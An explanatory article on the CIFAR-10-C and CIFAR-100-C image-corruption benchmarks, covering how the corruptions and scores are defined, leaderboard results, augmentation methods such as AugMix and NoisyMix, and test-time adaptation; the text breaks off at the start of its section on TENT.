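# CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C: testing image classifiers on corrupted pictures

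## How the corrupted images are made and how a model is scored

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are collections of deliberately damaged photographs. Researchers use them to measure how well an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, handles noise, blur, bad weather and poor image processing. Researchers usually test classifiers on pictures from the same source as the training pictures, but a high score on those is weak evidence of how well a classifier will do on lower-quality ones.

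CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are built from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets from 2009. Each of the original datasets holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, including airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks, and CIFAR-100 has 100 narrower ones. Because the images are so small, experiments take little compute. The "C" stands for corruption, which means a programmed change to an image that leaves its label valid, such as blurring a photograph of a frog. Only the test images have corrupted versions. A developer trains a model on ordinary images and then tests it on the corrupted ones.

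A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Corruption is one kind of shift that a program can produce. A common way to prepare a model for shift is data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the training images, such as cropped or mirrored ones. Augmentation complicates the test because an alteration used in training may closely resemble one of the corruptions.

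### Average damage and worst-case damage

The corruptions come from a paper about a bigger dataset. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C out of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and released CIFAR-10-C as a small companion. They define corruption robustness as a classifier's expected accuracy over a set of corruptions:

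$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\,[A_c(f)],\qquad A_c(f)=P_{(x,y)\sim D}\bigl(f(c(x))=y\bigr)$$

Here f is the classifier, c is a corruption from the set C, and $A_c(f)$ is the classifier's accuracy on images with that corruption. An image x and its correct label y come from D, the distribution of the ordinary data. Nobody chooses c with f in mind. Adversarial robustness, the more heavily studied property, concerns changes that somebody computes in order to make one particular model err. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as

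$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\left(f(x+\delta)=y\right)$$

where δ is a change to the pixel values and b is a small limit on its size. Read literally, this formula makes a single δ serve for every image. The usual definition is harsher. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted δ.

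Corruption robustness is also easier to measure than adversarial robustness. On a fixed set of images, it takes one pass through the images and a count of the correct answers. Exact adversarial robustness is infeasible to compute for most networks, so researchers run the best attacks they have and report the model's accuracy under them, which may be higher than the true figure but never lower. Adversarial changes are usually too small for a person to notice, while many corruptions are easy to see.

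In principle, C should reflect how often each kind of damage occurs in the world. The benchmark instead weights every corruption on its list equally, so a score is an average over that list and doesn't predict how well a model will do on images from any particular camera.

### Fifteen corruptions and four spares

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 corruptions in four families. They added one extra corruption per family for researchers to tune their methods on, and these extras don't count toward the main score.

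| Family | Main corruptions | Extra |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturate |

Most of the names are self-explanatory. Shot noise imitates the graininess caused by the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise scatters extreme values over the picture, as bit errors can. An elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions. Among the extra corruptions, speckle noise tends to be stronger on brighter pixels, spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens, and saturate makes colours stronger or weaker.

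Each corruption comes in five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). YAMLE, a Python library, includes an adaptation of the authors' code with separate settings for images of 32×32 pixels or less. For one corruption from each family the settings are these:

| Corruption | Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | spread of the noise (pixel scale 0 to 1) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
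| Defocus blur | disk radius in pixels | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Fog | amount of fog | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pixelation | width of the shrunken image in pixels | 30 | 28 | 27 | 24 | 20 |

For Gaussian noise, the program rescales the pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 and adds to each a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. It then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, and scales the values back to 0–255. At severity 5, the typical change is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps.

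Defocus blur imitates an out-of-focus lens, which smears each point of light into a disk. The code replaces every pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. At severities 1 to 3 the disk's radius is half a pixel or less, so it covers a single pixel and adds no blur. All the blur at these levels comes from a light Gaussian smoothing that the code applies to soften the disk's edge. At severity 4 the average includes the four nearest neighbours, and at severity 5 it includes the whole 3×3 block. Based on the weights, a pixel's own value makes up roughly 84%, 62%, 45%, 20% and 11% of the result at the five levels.

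To add fog, the code generates a cloud pattern with the diamond-square algorithm, which starts from a coarse grid of points and fills in each midpoint with the average of its neighbours plus a random offset. It then halves the spacing and repeats with smaller offsets until every pixel has a value. The code multiplies this map by the amount in the table, adds it to all three colour channels, and scales the sum back down. For a picture that contains pure white, this scaling leaves the original with about 83% of its contrast at severity 1 and 40% at severity 5. A second setting makes the cloud patchier as severity rises. The code generates a new cloud for each image.

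Pixelation is the simplest of the four. The code shrinks the picture, to 20×20 pixels at severity 5, and enlarges it again to 32×32.

The same code uses much harsher settings for larger pictures. Gaussian noise for ImageNet-sized images runs from 0.08 to 0.38, so the strongest CIFAR noise would fall between severities 1 and 2 on that scale. Severity 5 is only the top of each dataset's own scale, so it can't be compared across datasets.

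*CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), the data release, stores the corrupted images as arrays of numbers. In each image file, the first 10,000 images are the test set at severity 1 and the last 10,000 are the same test set at severity 5, with the other levels in between. All the image files share one label file. With 19 corruptions, five severities and 10,000 test images, there are 950,000 images in total. At three bytes per pixel, they should take up 2.9 gigabytes, which matches the download size. CIFAR-100-C has the same 19 corruptions and five levels, according to stable_datasets, a library of dataset loaders. The main score uses 750,000 images from each set.

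In the README of their code repository, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer that people test on the stored ImageNet-C images instead of generating new corruptions, so that every evaluation uses identical pictures. The same reasoning applies to CIFAR, since much of the damage is random. Unlike the CIFAR arrays, which need no compression, the ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage.

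### From errors to a single number

Fog at severity 3 may be much harder than brightness at severity 3, so Hendrycks and Dietterich do not average raw errors. They divide by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom in computer vision. Write E for the share of images a model gets wrong, s for severity and c for the corruption. The corruption error of a model f is then

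$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by construction and lower is better.

A model can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on everything, clean pictures included. To separate that from robustness proper, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each model's clean error before dividing:

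$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE, which can differ greatly from the mCE. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. With JPEG compression, for example, ResNet-50 misclassifies about 47% of the images and AlexNet about 61%, but compression raises ResNet-50's error by about 23 points, from 23.9% on clean images, and AlexNet's by only about 17. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. That was not true of every newer design they tested. ResNeXt-50, with a clean error of 22.9%, had an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6.

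Relative mCE is misleading without the clean error. A model that guesses at random on every picture has the same error on clean and corrupted pictures, so its relative mCE is zero.

All of these results are for ImageNet-C. The 2019 paper provides CIFAR-10-C as a download but reports no scores on it, and its table of AlexNet errors covers only ImageNet-C. In an early README, which survives in a copy of the repository, Hendrycks and Dietterich recommended the CIFAR set for quick experiments but warned that improvements on it "may be much less indicative of ImageNet-C improvements". The later version omits this warning.

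CIFAR papers therefore usually skip the division and report a plain average, as error or as accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any reference model will do, even an imaginary one that is always wrong, and dividing by that model's 100% error gives the plain average error. Some papers still call this average "mCE", the name of the divided score. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports an "mCE" on CIFAR-10-C that is the average error over all corruptions and severities. Such a figure can't be compared directly with ResNet-50's 76.7, so readers have to check how each paper defines the term.

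### One network, two headline numbers

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues maintain, also uses the plain average over all 15 corruptions and five severities. It labels the result "robust accuracy", the same label it uses for accuracy under adversarial attack, although the two measure different things. Its lowest-ranked entry on CIFAR-10-C is a WideResNet-28-10, a network 28 layers deep and ten times the usual width, with no special training. The network correctly classifies 94.78% of clean test images and 73.46% of corrupted ones.

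A second group of researchers studies test-time adaptation, which means adjusting a trained model with the unlabelled test images it is about to classify. They compare their results with an unadapted model, whose reported score looks far worse. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), lists an average error of 43.5% (56.5% accuracy) for an unadapted WideResNet-28.

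These are very probably the same trained network. Weights & Biases' *Tent Example* runs TENT, one of the best-known adaptation methods, on RobustBench's default WideResNet-28-10 with a clean accuracy of 94.78%, which matches the leaderboard's figure to two decimals. The survey's 43.5% very likely comes from those weights too, though this is an inference.

RobustBench averages over all five severities, while Maharana and colleagues average over severity 5 alone. If the network is the same, its average error over severities 1 to 4 must be about 22%, a little over half its error at severity 5. In that case, corruption lowers the model's accuracy by 21 points averaged over all five severities, or by 38 points at severity 5. Comparing an adaptation paper's severity-5 result with a leaderboard entry, which is easy to do by accident, makes the adapted model look much worse than it is.

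The leaderboard and the survey are hard to merge because Croce and colleagues accept only models that run no optimisation while classifying, which excludes many adaptation methods.

The survey also gives the unadapted network's error on each corruption at severity 5:

| Family | Error at severity 5 (%) | Family average |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 72.3, shot 65.7, impulse 72.9 | 70.3 |
| Blur | defocus 46.9, glass 54.3, motion 34.8, zoom 42.0 | 44.5 |
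| Weather | snow 25.1, frost 41.3, fog 26.0, brightness 9.3 | 25.4 |
| Digital | contrast 46.7, elastic 26.6, pixelation 58.5, JPEG 30.3 | 40.5 |

Strong brightening lowers the network's accuracy by only a few percentage points, but the network misclassifies nearly three in four pictures with impulse noise, even though noise at that level replaces only 7% of the colour values under YAMLE's settings. Five corruptions (the three kinds of noise, glass blur and pixelation) produce half of all the errors. A method that cut the error on each kind of noise to 30% and changed nothing else would lower the overall error from 43.5% to about 35.5%, and the average alone would not show that the whole gain came from noise.

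For CIFAR-100-C, Maharana and colleagues report an error of 46.5% without adaptation, also at severity 5. This result comes from a different network, a ResNeXt-29, so the small gap between 43.5% and 46.5% doesn't show how much harder the 100-class set is.

### What a model may train on

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on any of the test corruptions, and to state it clearly if they do. Judging by the noise figures, adding noise to the training pictures would be an easy way to improve a score. They allow cropping, mirroring, distortions that aren't in the test, such as uniform noise, and extra training data. They offer the four spare corruptions for choosing settings, so that researchers don't have to tune a method on the 15 used for scoring.

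Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the benchmark to measure how a model handles corruptions it has not seen before. People do this well and can usually recognise a friend through an unfamiliar photo filter. Networks can learn to handle one corruption without getting better at others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur did not help with other types. If a model were trained on the test corruptions, its score would overstate its robustness to other corruptions.

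RobustBench discloses this kind of overlap between training and test corruptions. One model on its leaderboard was trained with Gaussian noise in half of each batch, and RobustBench notes beside the entry that Gaussian noise is one of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

Raj and colleagues begin training on heavily blurred images and sharpen them over time. They use Gaussian blur and correctly point out that it is not among the 15 main corruptions. But in the CIFAR-sized settings, defocus blur at severities 1 to 3 is effectively Gaussian blur, because the disk covers only one pixel. Their method follows the rule against training on the test corruptions, yet it still gives the network practice on something very close to one. Many other augmentations do the same, and the rule doesn't define how similar to a test corruption an augmentation can be.

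### Confidence as well as accuracy

Researchers also use the sets to check whether a model stays calibrated as pictures get worse. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019), which tracked calibration as severity increased, made corrupted images a standard test of it. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares adversarial training methods on clean, attacked and corrupted images. It measures a related property, whether a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones, so that the model can decline to answer when its confidence is low. Several of the methods raised accuracy under attack but made this ranking worse.

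## Training methods that raise the score

In August 2025, the two best models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10-C leaderboard each classified 92.78% of the images correctly, an error rate of about 7%. The plain WideResNet-28-10 at the bottom had an error rate of 27%. Most of the improvement comes from altering the training pictures, and the methods differ mainly in which alterations they use.

### Noise helps with noise and hurts with fog

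An ordinary network makes its worst errors on noisy pictures. Training on such pictures can reduce those errors but increase errors on other corruptions. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on pictures with added Gaussian noise of random strength, up to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Accuracy rose from 68% to 92% on shot noise, but fell from 90% to 72% on fog and from 82% to 57% on reduced contrast.

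Their explanation rests on image frequencies. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and make up its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and make up its fine texture. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so it swamps the fine texture first. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low frequencies. To place a corruption C on this scale, Yin and colleagues subtract the original picture X from the corrupted one, remove the lowest frequencies from the difference with a filter H, and compute the share of energy that is left:

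$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

On this account, a network trained with noise relies less on fine texture and more on low frequencies. This protects it against noise, and also against blur, which mostly destroys fine texture, but it makes the network more vulnerable to fog.

Yin and colleagues test the explanation without training on noise. They put a filter in front of the network that keeps only about the lowest 22% of frequency components. If the explanation is right, the filter should produce the same pattern of gains and losses. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

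| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Glass blur | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96 | 68 | 57 | 85 | 90 | 82 |
| Gaussian noise | 94 | 92 | 80 | 84 | 72 | 57 |
| Adversarial | 87 | 83 | 80 | 84 | 73 | 77 |
| Low-frequency filter | 92 | 74 | 88 | 91 | 82 | 69 |
| AutoAugment | 97 | 78 | 76 | 92 | 95 | 95 |

The filter helps with noise and blur but hurts performance on fog and contrast. Noise training follows this pattern less closely. It helps a lot with glass blur, does nothing for defocus blur and makes performance on motion blur slightly worse.

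The frequency explanation is a decent guide to high-frequency corruptions but a poor guide to improving accuracy on low-frequency ones such as fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as the fog corruption, and accuracy on severity-5 fog dropped from 74% to 46%. If frequency were all that mattered, this training should have protected the network against fog. They suggest that a network can ignore fine texture but not low frequencies, because low frequencies carry most of the information that identifies the object.

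AutoAugment, in the last row, is a set of image edits that an automatic search tuned for clean accuracy. Even without its brightness and contrast edits, it improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, including fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues took this result as a sign that varied edits avoid the trade-off that comes with adding noise. The 15 corruptions include speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost, so the overall averages aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

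The leaderboard's own noise-trained model scores 85.04%. It comes from *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021), in which the network reached only 80.5% when every training picture was noisy, and 85.0% when half were. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and in that many dimensions random noise of strength σ nearly always has about the same total size, σ√3072, or roughly 2.8 for σ = 0.05. A network trained only on noisy pictures therefore almost never sees anything closer to the originals. Its loss was lower at the noise level it trained on than on clean images, a problem that leaving half the pictures clean largely fixes.

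Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so Kireev and colleagues report the 85% for illustration only. They add that dropping Gaussian noise from the average wouldn't make the comparison fair, because training on it also helps with the other kinds of noise.

### Adversarial training needs a small radius

Adversarial training replaces random noise with the most harmful change that fits within a limit:

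$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, ℓ is the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer), and ε is the radius, the largest permitted change. Under the ℓ∞ limit, no colour value may change by more than ε, while under the ℓ2 limit, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε.

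It isn't obvious that adversarial training should help with corruptions, which change a picture far more than its limits on perturbation size allow. Early results conflicted. One group reported gains on CIFAR-10-C, but Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) later found in *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust Against Diverse Image Corruptions* that ℓ∞ adversarial training could strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, most of all on fog and contrast.

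Kireev and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the radius. Earlier researchers had tested published models built to withstand attacks, usually with a radius of ε = 8/255, or eight brightness steps. A ResNet-18 scored 74.6% on CIFAR-10-C with ordinary training, 73.8% with ε = 8/255, and 82.7% with ε = 1/255. A large radius lowers accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. The ℓ2 version scored slightly higher, 83.4%, using a radius of 0.1, which is about a tenth of the size of typical corruptions. Accuracy on fog and contrast still fell.

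The gain depends heavily on the dataset. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the ℓ2 version raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%, so the large improvement on CIFAR-10-C is weak evidence that the method helps as much on larger images.

Kireev and colleagues then developed a variant called RLAT, which perturbs the activations in the network's inner layers as well as the pixels. The idea comes from LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look by comparing a network's activations on them. Searching for a picture with the worst activations is slow, so RLAT alters the activations directly, in a single step, whether or not any real picture could produce them. RLAT scores 84.1% alone, and adding it to AugMix, the method described below, raises the score from 88.6% to 89.60% in the same set-up. The researchers chose their settings on the 15 test corruptions, but found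 that choosing on the spare corruptions led to the same results.

The leaderboard's other adversarially trained models, built to resist attacks, range from 76.37% to 88.23%. Four of them come from one paper, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), and share an architecture, the very large WideResNet-70-16, which makes them useful to compare:

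| Attack limit in training | Extra training data | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | no | 85.29 | 76.37 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | yes | 91.10 | 81.84 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | no | 90.90 | 84.90 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | yes | 94.74 | 87.68 |

The first model's accuracy drops only 9 points from clean to corrupted pictures, compared with 21 for the plain network. But its clean accuracy is so low that it is just 3 points ahead on corrupted pictures. Extra data and the milder limit each raise accuracy on both clean and corrupted pictures.

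These models can also do much worse on a single corruption than they do on average. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 pictures with severity-5 fog. The plain network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly.

### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, got most of the way to the top of the leaderboard with random combinations of simple edits. Their method, which appeared at ICLR 2020, treats each training picture x as follows:

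1. Draw three chains of edits. A chain has one to three edits, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or posterizing it (reducing the number of colour levels). Where an edit has an adjustable strength, that is random too.
2. Apply each chain to a fresh copy of x, and average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend that average with the original picture, again with a random weight.

In symbols,

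$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

The weights w come from a Dirichlet(1,1,1) distribution, which makes every way of dividing a total of 1 among the three chains equally likely. The weight m is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, so the original is half of the blend on average. A long chain of edits can easily make a picture unrecognisable. Blending prevents this and still allows a very large number of possible results.

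The second half of the method is a change to the loss. The program makes two such blends of every picture, and the network assigns class probabilities to the original (p₀) and to both blends (p₁ and p₂). Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2)$$

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\right),\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{3}(p_0+p_1+p_2)$$

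The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, applied only to the original picture. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree, and λ sets its weight. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With only two classes, if the network gives "frog" 90% on the original and on one blend but 30% on the other blend, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.19. It is zero whenever all three predictions match, even on the wrong class, so the first term is needed to train the network to choose the right one.

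Hendrycks and Dietterich ruled out training on the test corruptions, so Hendrycks and colleagues started from AutoAugment's list of edits and removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out part of the picture. They also left out noise and blur.

Averaged over four architectures, AugMix cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5% and on CIFAR-100-C from 55.6% to 38.3%. Error on the uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images changed little, from 5.4% to 5.1%. On the leaderboard, AugMix reaches 88.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with a WideResNet-40-2 and 89.09% with a ResNeXt-29.

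Hendrycks and colleagues also took the method apart. For the WideResNet, the error on CIFAR-10-C was:

| Training | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 |
| AutoAugment, without the overlapping edits | 23.9 |
| One random chain per picture | 17.0 |
| One random chain, with the Jensen-Shannon loss | 14.7 |
| Mixed chains, without the Jensen-Shannon loss | 13.1 |
| Full AugMix | 11.2 |

A single random chain of edits produces nearly two thirds of the total improvement. It also does far better than AutoAugment's tuned combinations of the same kinds of edits, which suggests that variety matters more here than tuning. Mixing and the new loss each add a smaller gain.

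### The top of the leaderboard

Later methods mostly build on AugMix or something like it. One of the two models at 92.78%, from the paper *A Winning Hand* (2021), is an ensemble that combines the predictions of several networks. Each network is pruned to 95% sparsity, so only one weight in twenty remains. A single pruned network from the same paper, trained with AugMix, scores 90.94%, a little under two points below the ensemble. It beats both of the leaderboard's original AugMix models, but it has a different architecture, so the scores don't show how much of its lead comes from pruning.

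The other model at 92.78% is a single network trained with the method from *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated in 2022. The method keeps AugMix's edits and Jensen-Shannon loss and adds Mixup, which blends two training pictures and their labels, so the right answer may be 70% frog and 30% truck. It also injects noise into the pictures and the network's inner layers.

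*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) ranks third, at 92.17%. Its method passes training pictures through networks that turn one image into another, and adjusts those networks so that their output is hard for the classifier to label. Like adversarial training, it searches for the worst case, but it allows much larger and more natural-looking changes than a few brightness steps. RobustBench marks the entry as using extra data because the image-to-image networks had been trained on other datasets.

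None of the 23 entries on the August 2025 list came from a paper newer than 2022.

On CIFAR-100-C the methods rank in a similar order, but the gaps between them are wider. In the tables that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, the pruned ensemble scores 71.08%, the two AugMix models 64.11% and 65.14%, and the adversarially trained models between 49.46% and 56.95%. PRIME, a 2021 method that also combines random image transformations, ties with AugMix on CIFAR-10-C (89.05%) but beats it by three points on CIFAR-100-C (68.28%).

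### Generated pictures in the style of paintings

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues top both lists with a newer result in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025). They train a WideResNet-28-4, the architecture NoisyMix uses, on a mixture of real CIFAR photographs and pictures generated by a diffusion model. About half the pictures in each pass come from a pool of a million generated ones.

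Generated pictures often have slightly wrong textures. Siedel and colleagues therefore repaint some of the pictures, real and generated, in the style of one of 1,000 paintings. A pretrained network turns the picture and the painting into features, c and s, and the method gives the picture's features the mean μ and spread σ of the painting's:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s)$$

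A decoder then turns the result back into an image. This keeps the shapes but makes the texture arbitrary, so the classifier has to rely more on shape. The repainted pictures are much worse than the originals by the standard measure of image quality, yet they are better for training. The recipe also includes TrivialAugment, which applies one random edit of random strength, along with random erasing and kinds of noise that don't appear in the test.

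After 600 passes through the training data, the network reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C. A version with added noise in the inner layers reached 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. Siedel and colleagues reran NoisyMix for the same 600 passes and got 92.8% and 72.78%. They report the best of three runs, which raises the figures slightly. That could matter for the 0.7-point lead on CIFAR-10-C, but the 2.1-point lead on CIFAR-100-C is more convincing.

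The paintings and generated pictures together add only about one or two points of accuracy. In shorter runs, TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise alone reached 91.71% on CIFAR-10-C and 71.16% on CIFAR-100-C, already well above AugMix, while the full recipe reached 92.41% and 72.86%. On their own, generated pictures raised CIFAR-10-C accuracy only from 71.55% to 72.76%. The repainting also makes each pass take about 2.7 times as long as in ordinary training.

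The main results, in percent, are these:

| Method | Architecture | Year | Clean, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | – | 94.78 | 73.46 | – |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, no extra data | WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | 85.29 | 76.37 | 49.46 |
| Gaussian noise (also in the test) | PreActResNet-18 | 2021 | 93.24 | 85.04 | – |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, extra data | WideResNet-70-16 | 2021 | 95.74 | 88.23 | – |
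| AugMix | WideResNet-40-2 | 2019 | 95.08 | 88.82 | 64.11 |
| AugMix | ResNeXt-29 | 2019 | 95.83 | 89.09 | 65.14 |
| AugMix and RLAT | ResNet-18 | 2021 | 94.75 | 89.60 | – |
| Adversarial augmentations | ResNet-50 | 2021 | 94.93 | 92.17 | – |
| Ensemble of pruned networks | WideResNet-18-2 | 2021 | 96.56 | 92.78 | 71.08 |
| NoisyMix | WideResNet-28-4 | 2022 | 96.73 | 92.78 | 72.06 |
| NoisyMix, 600-pass rerun | WideResNet-28-4 | 2025 | 96.86 | 92.8 | 72.78 |
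| Generated and repainted pictures | WideResNet-28-4 | 2025 | 97.01 | 93.54 | 74.9 |

Unlike the two methods above it, the method in the last row benefits indirectly from data outside CIFAR. Its repainting network was trained on ImageNet, and the paintings also come from elsewhere. RobustBench flagged the adversarial-augmentation entry for the same kind of indirect help, so it would presumably flag this one.

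### Models that start from other data

That advantage is much greater for large pretrained models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that today's web-scraped training sets already contain common corruptions such as blur and JPEG damage, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to a model trained on those sets. The same objection applies if someone fine-tunes such a model on CIFAR (trains it a little further on the CIFAR pictures) and then tests it on CIFAR-10-C. The score would still measure the model's accuracy on damaged pictures, but it would not be comparable with the score of a network trained only on 50,000 CIFAR photographs.

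Siedel and colleagues' results on TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 of ImageNet's classes, suggest how large the head start from pretraining can be. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on TinyImageNet for 20 passes, without any of their special augmentation, classified 54.6% of the corrupted test pictures correctly. Their best WideResNet, trained from scratch for 600 passes with their full method, classified 49.8% correctly.

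## Adapting a trained model to the corrupted test images

The leaderboard is meant to measure how well a model that is fixed after training classifies images with corruptions that were not in its training data. Test-time adaptation updates the model using the unlabelled test images, so the resulting score measures how well the model performs after adjusting to those corruptions.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, argue that testing a model after it adapts to the corruption is often more realistic. Dirt on a factory camera affects every picture until someone cleans the lens, and a sandstorm can affect thousands of frames from a car's camera. They want benchmarks to report adapted scores beside the ordinary ones. The benefit of their method depends heavily on the corruption staying the same. On ImageNet-C,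 it cut ResNet-50's error from 60.8% to 49.3% when it adapted to one corruption and severity at a time. In a control experiment that shuffled corruptions and severities together, the error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

The method works on the batch-normalisation layers found in most convolutional networks. Such a layer takes each feature z (the output of one of the network's filters), subtracts its mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

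$$\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

During training, μ and σ come from the current batch. Afterwards the network normally uses fixed averages from the training set, and these are wrong for corrupted pictures if the corruption shifts the features. Schneider and colleagues replace them with a mixture of training statistics (s) and test statistics (t):

$$w=\frac{n}{N+n},\qquad \mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2$$

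Here w is the weight given to the test statistics, n is the number of test images, and N is the number of images that the training statistics count as. With N = 0, the method ignores the training statistics, and with a very large N, the adapted network behaves almost like the ordinary one. The method needs no labels and doesn't change the learned weights.

Suppose a feature that responds to edges has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training pictures, and fog lowers these to 0.8 and 0.4. A picture with strong edges that would score 3 in clear weather scores 1.2 in fog. Using the training statistics, the layer computes (1.2 − 2)/1 = −0.8, as if the edges were unusually weak. Using the fog statistics, it computes (1.2 − 0.8)/0.4 = 1, the same as in clear weather. If the layer blends the two sets of statistics with N = 16, a batch of 16 foggy pictures raises the value only to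 −0.26, while a batch of 200 raises it to 0.66.

On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, new statistics alone cut the plain WideResNet-28's error from 43.5% to 20.4%. The gain varied widely between corruptions and was largest on Gaussian noise, where the error fell from 72.3% to 28.1%. On JPEG compression, it fell only from 30.3% to 27.3%. Schneider and colleagues conclude from their ImageNet-C results that the features a network uses are often still present in corrupted images, and that the network makes errors because the features' averages have shifted.

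The method also helps networks already trained for robustness. For a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, it lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 65.3 to 51.0. It barely changed the mCE of a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures (51.7 before, 51.6 after), perhaps because that network's statistics hardly shift under corruption.

### TENT: learning from confident predictions

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go further and train the network on its own predictions. They use the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, a measure of how undecided the network is:

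$$H(p)=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c$$

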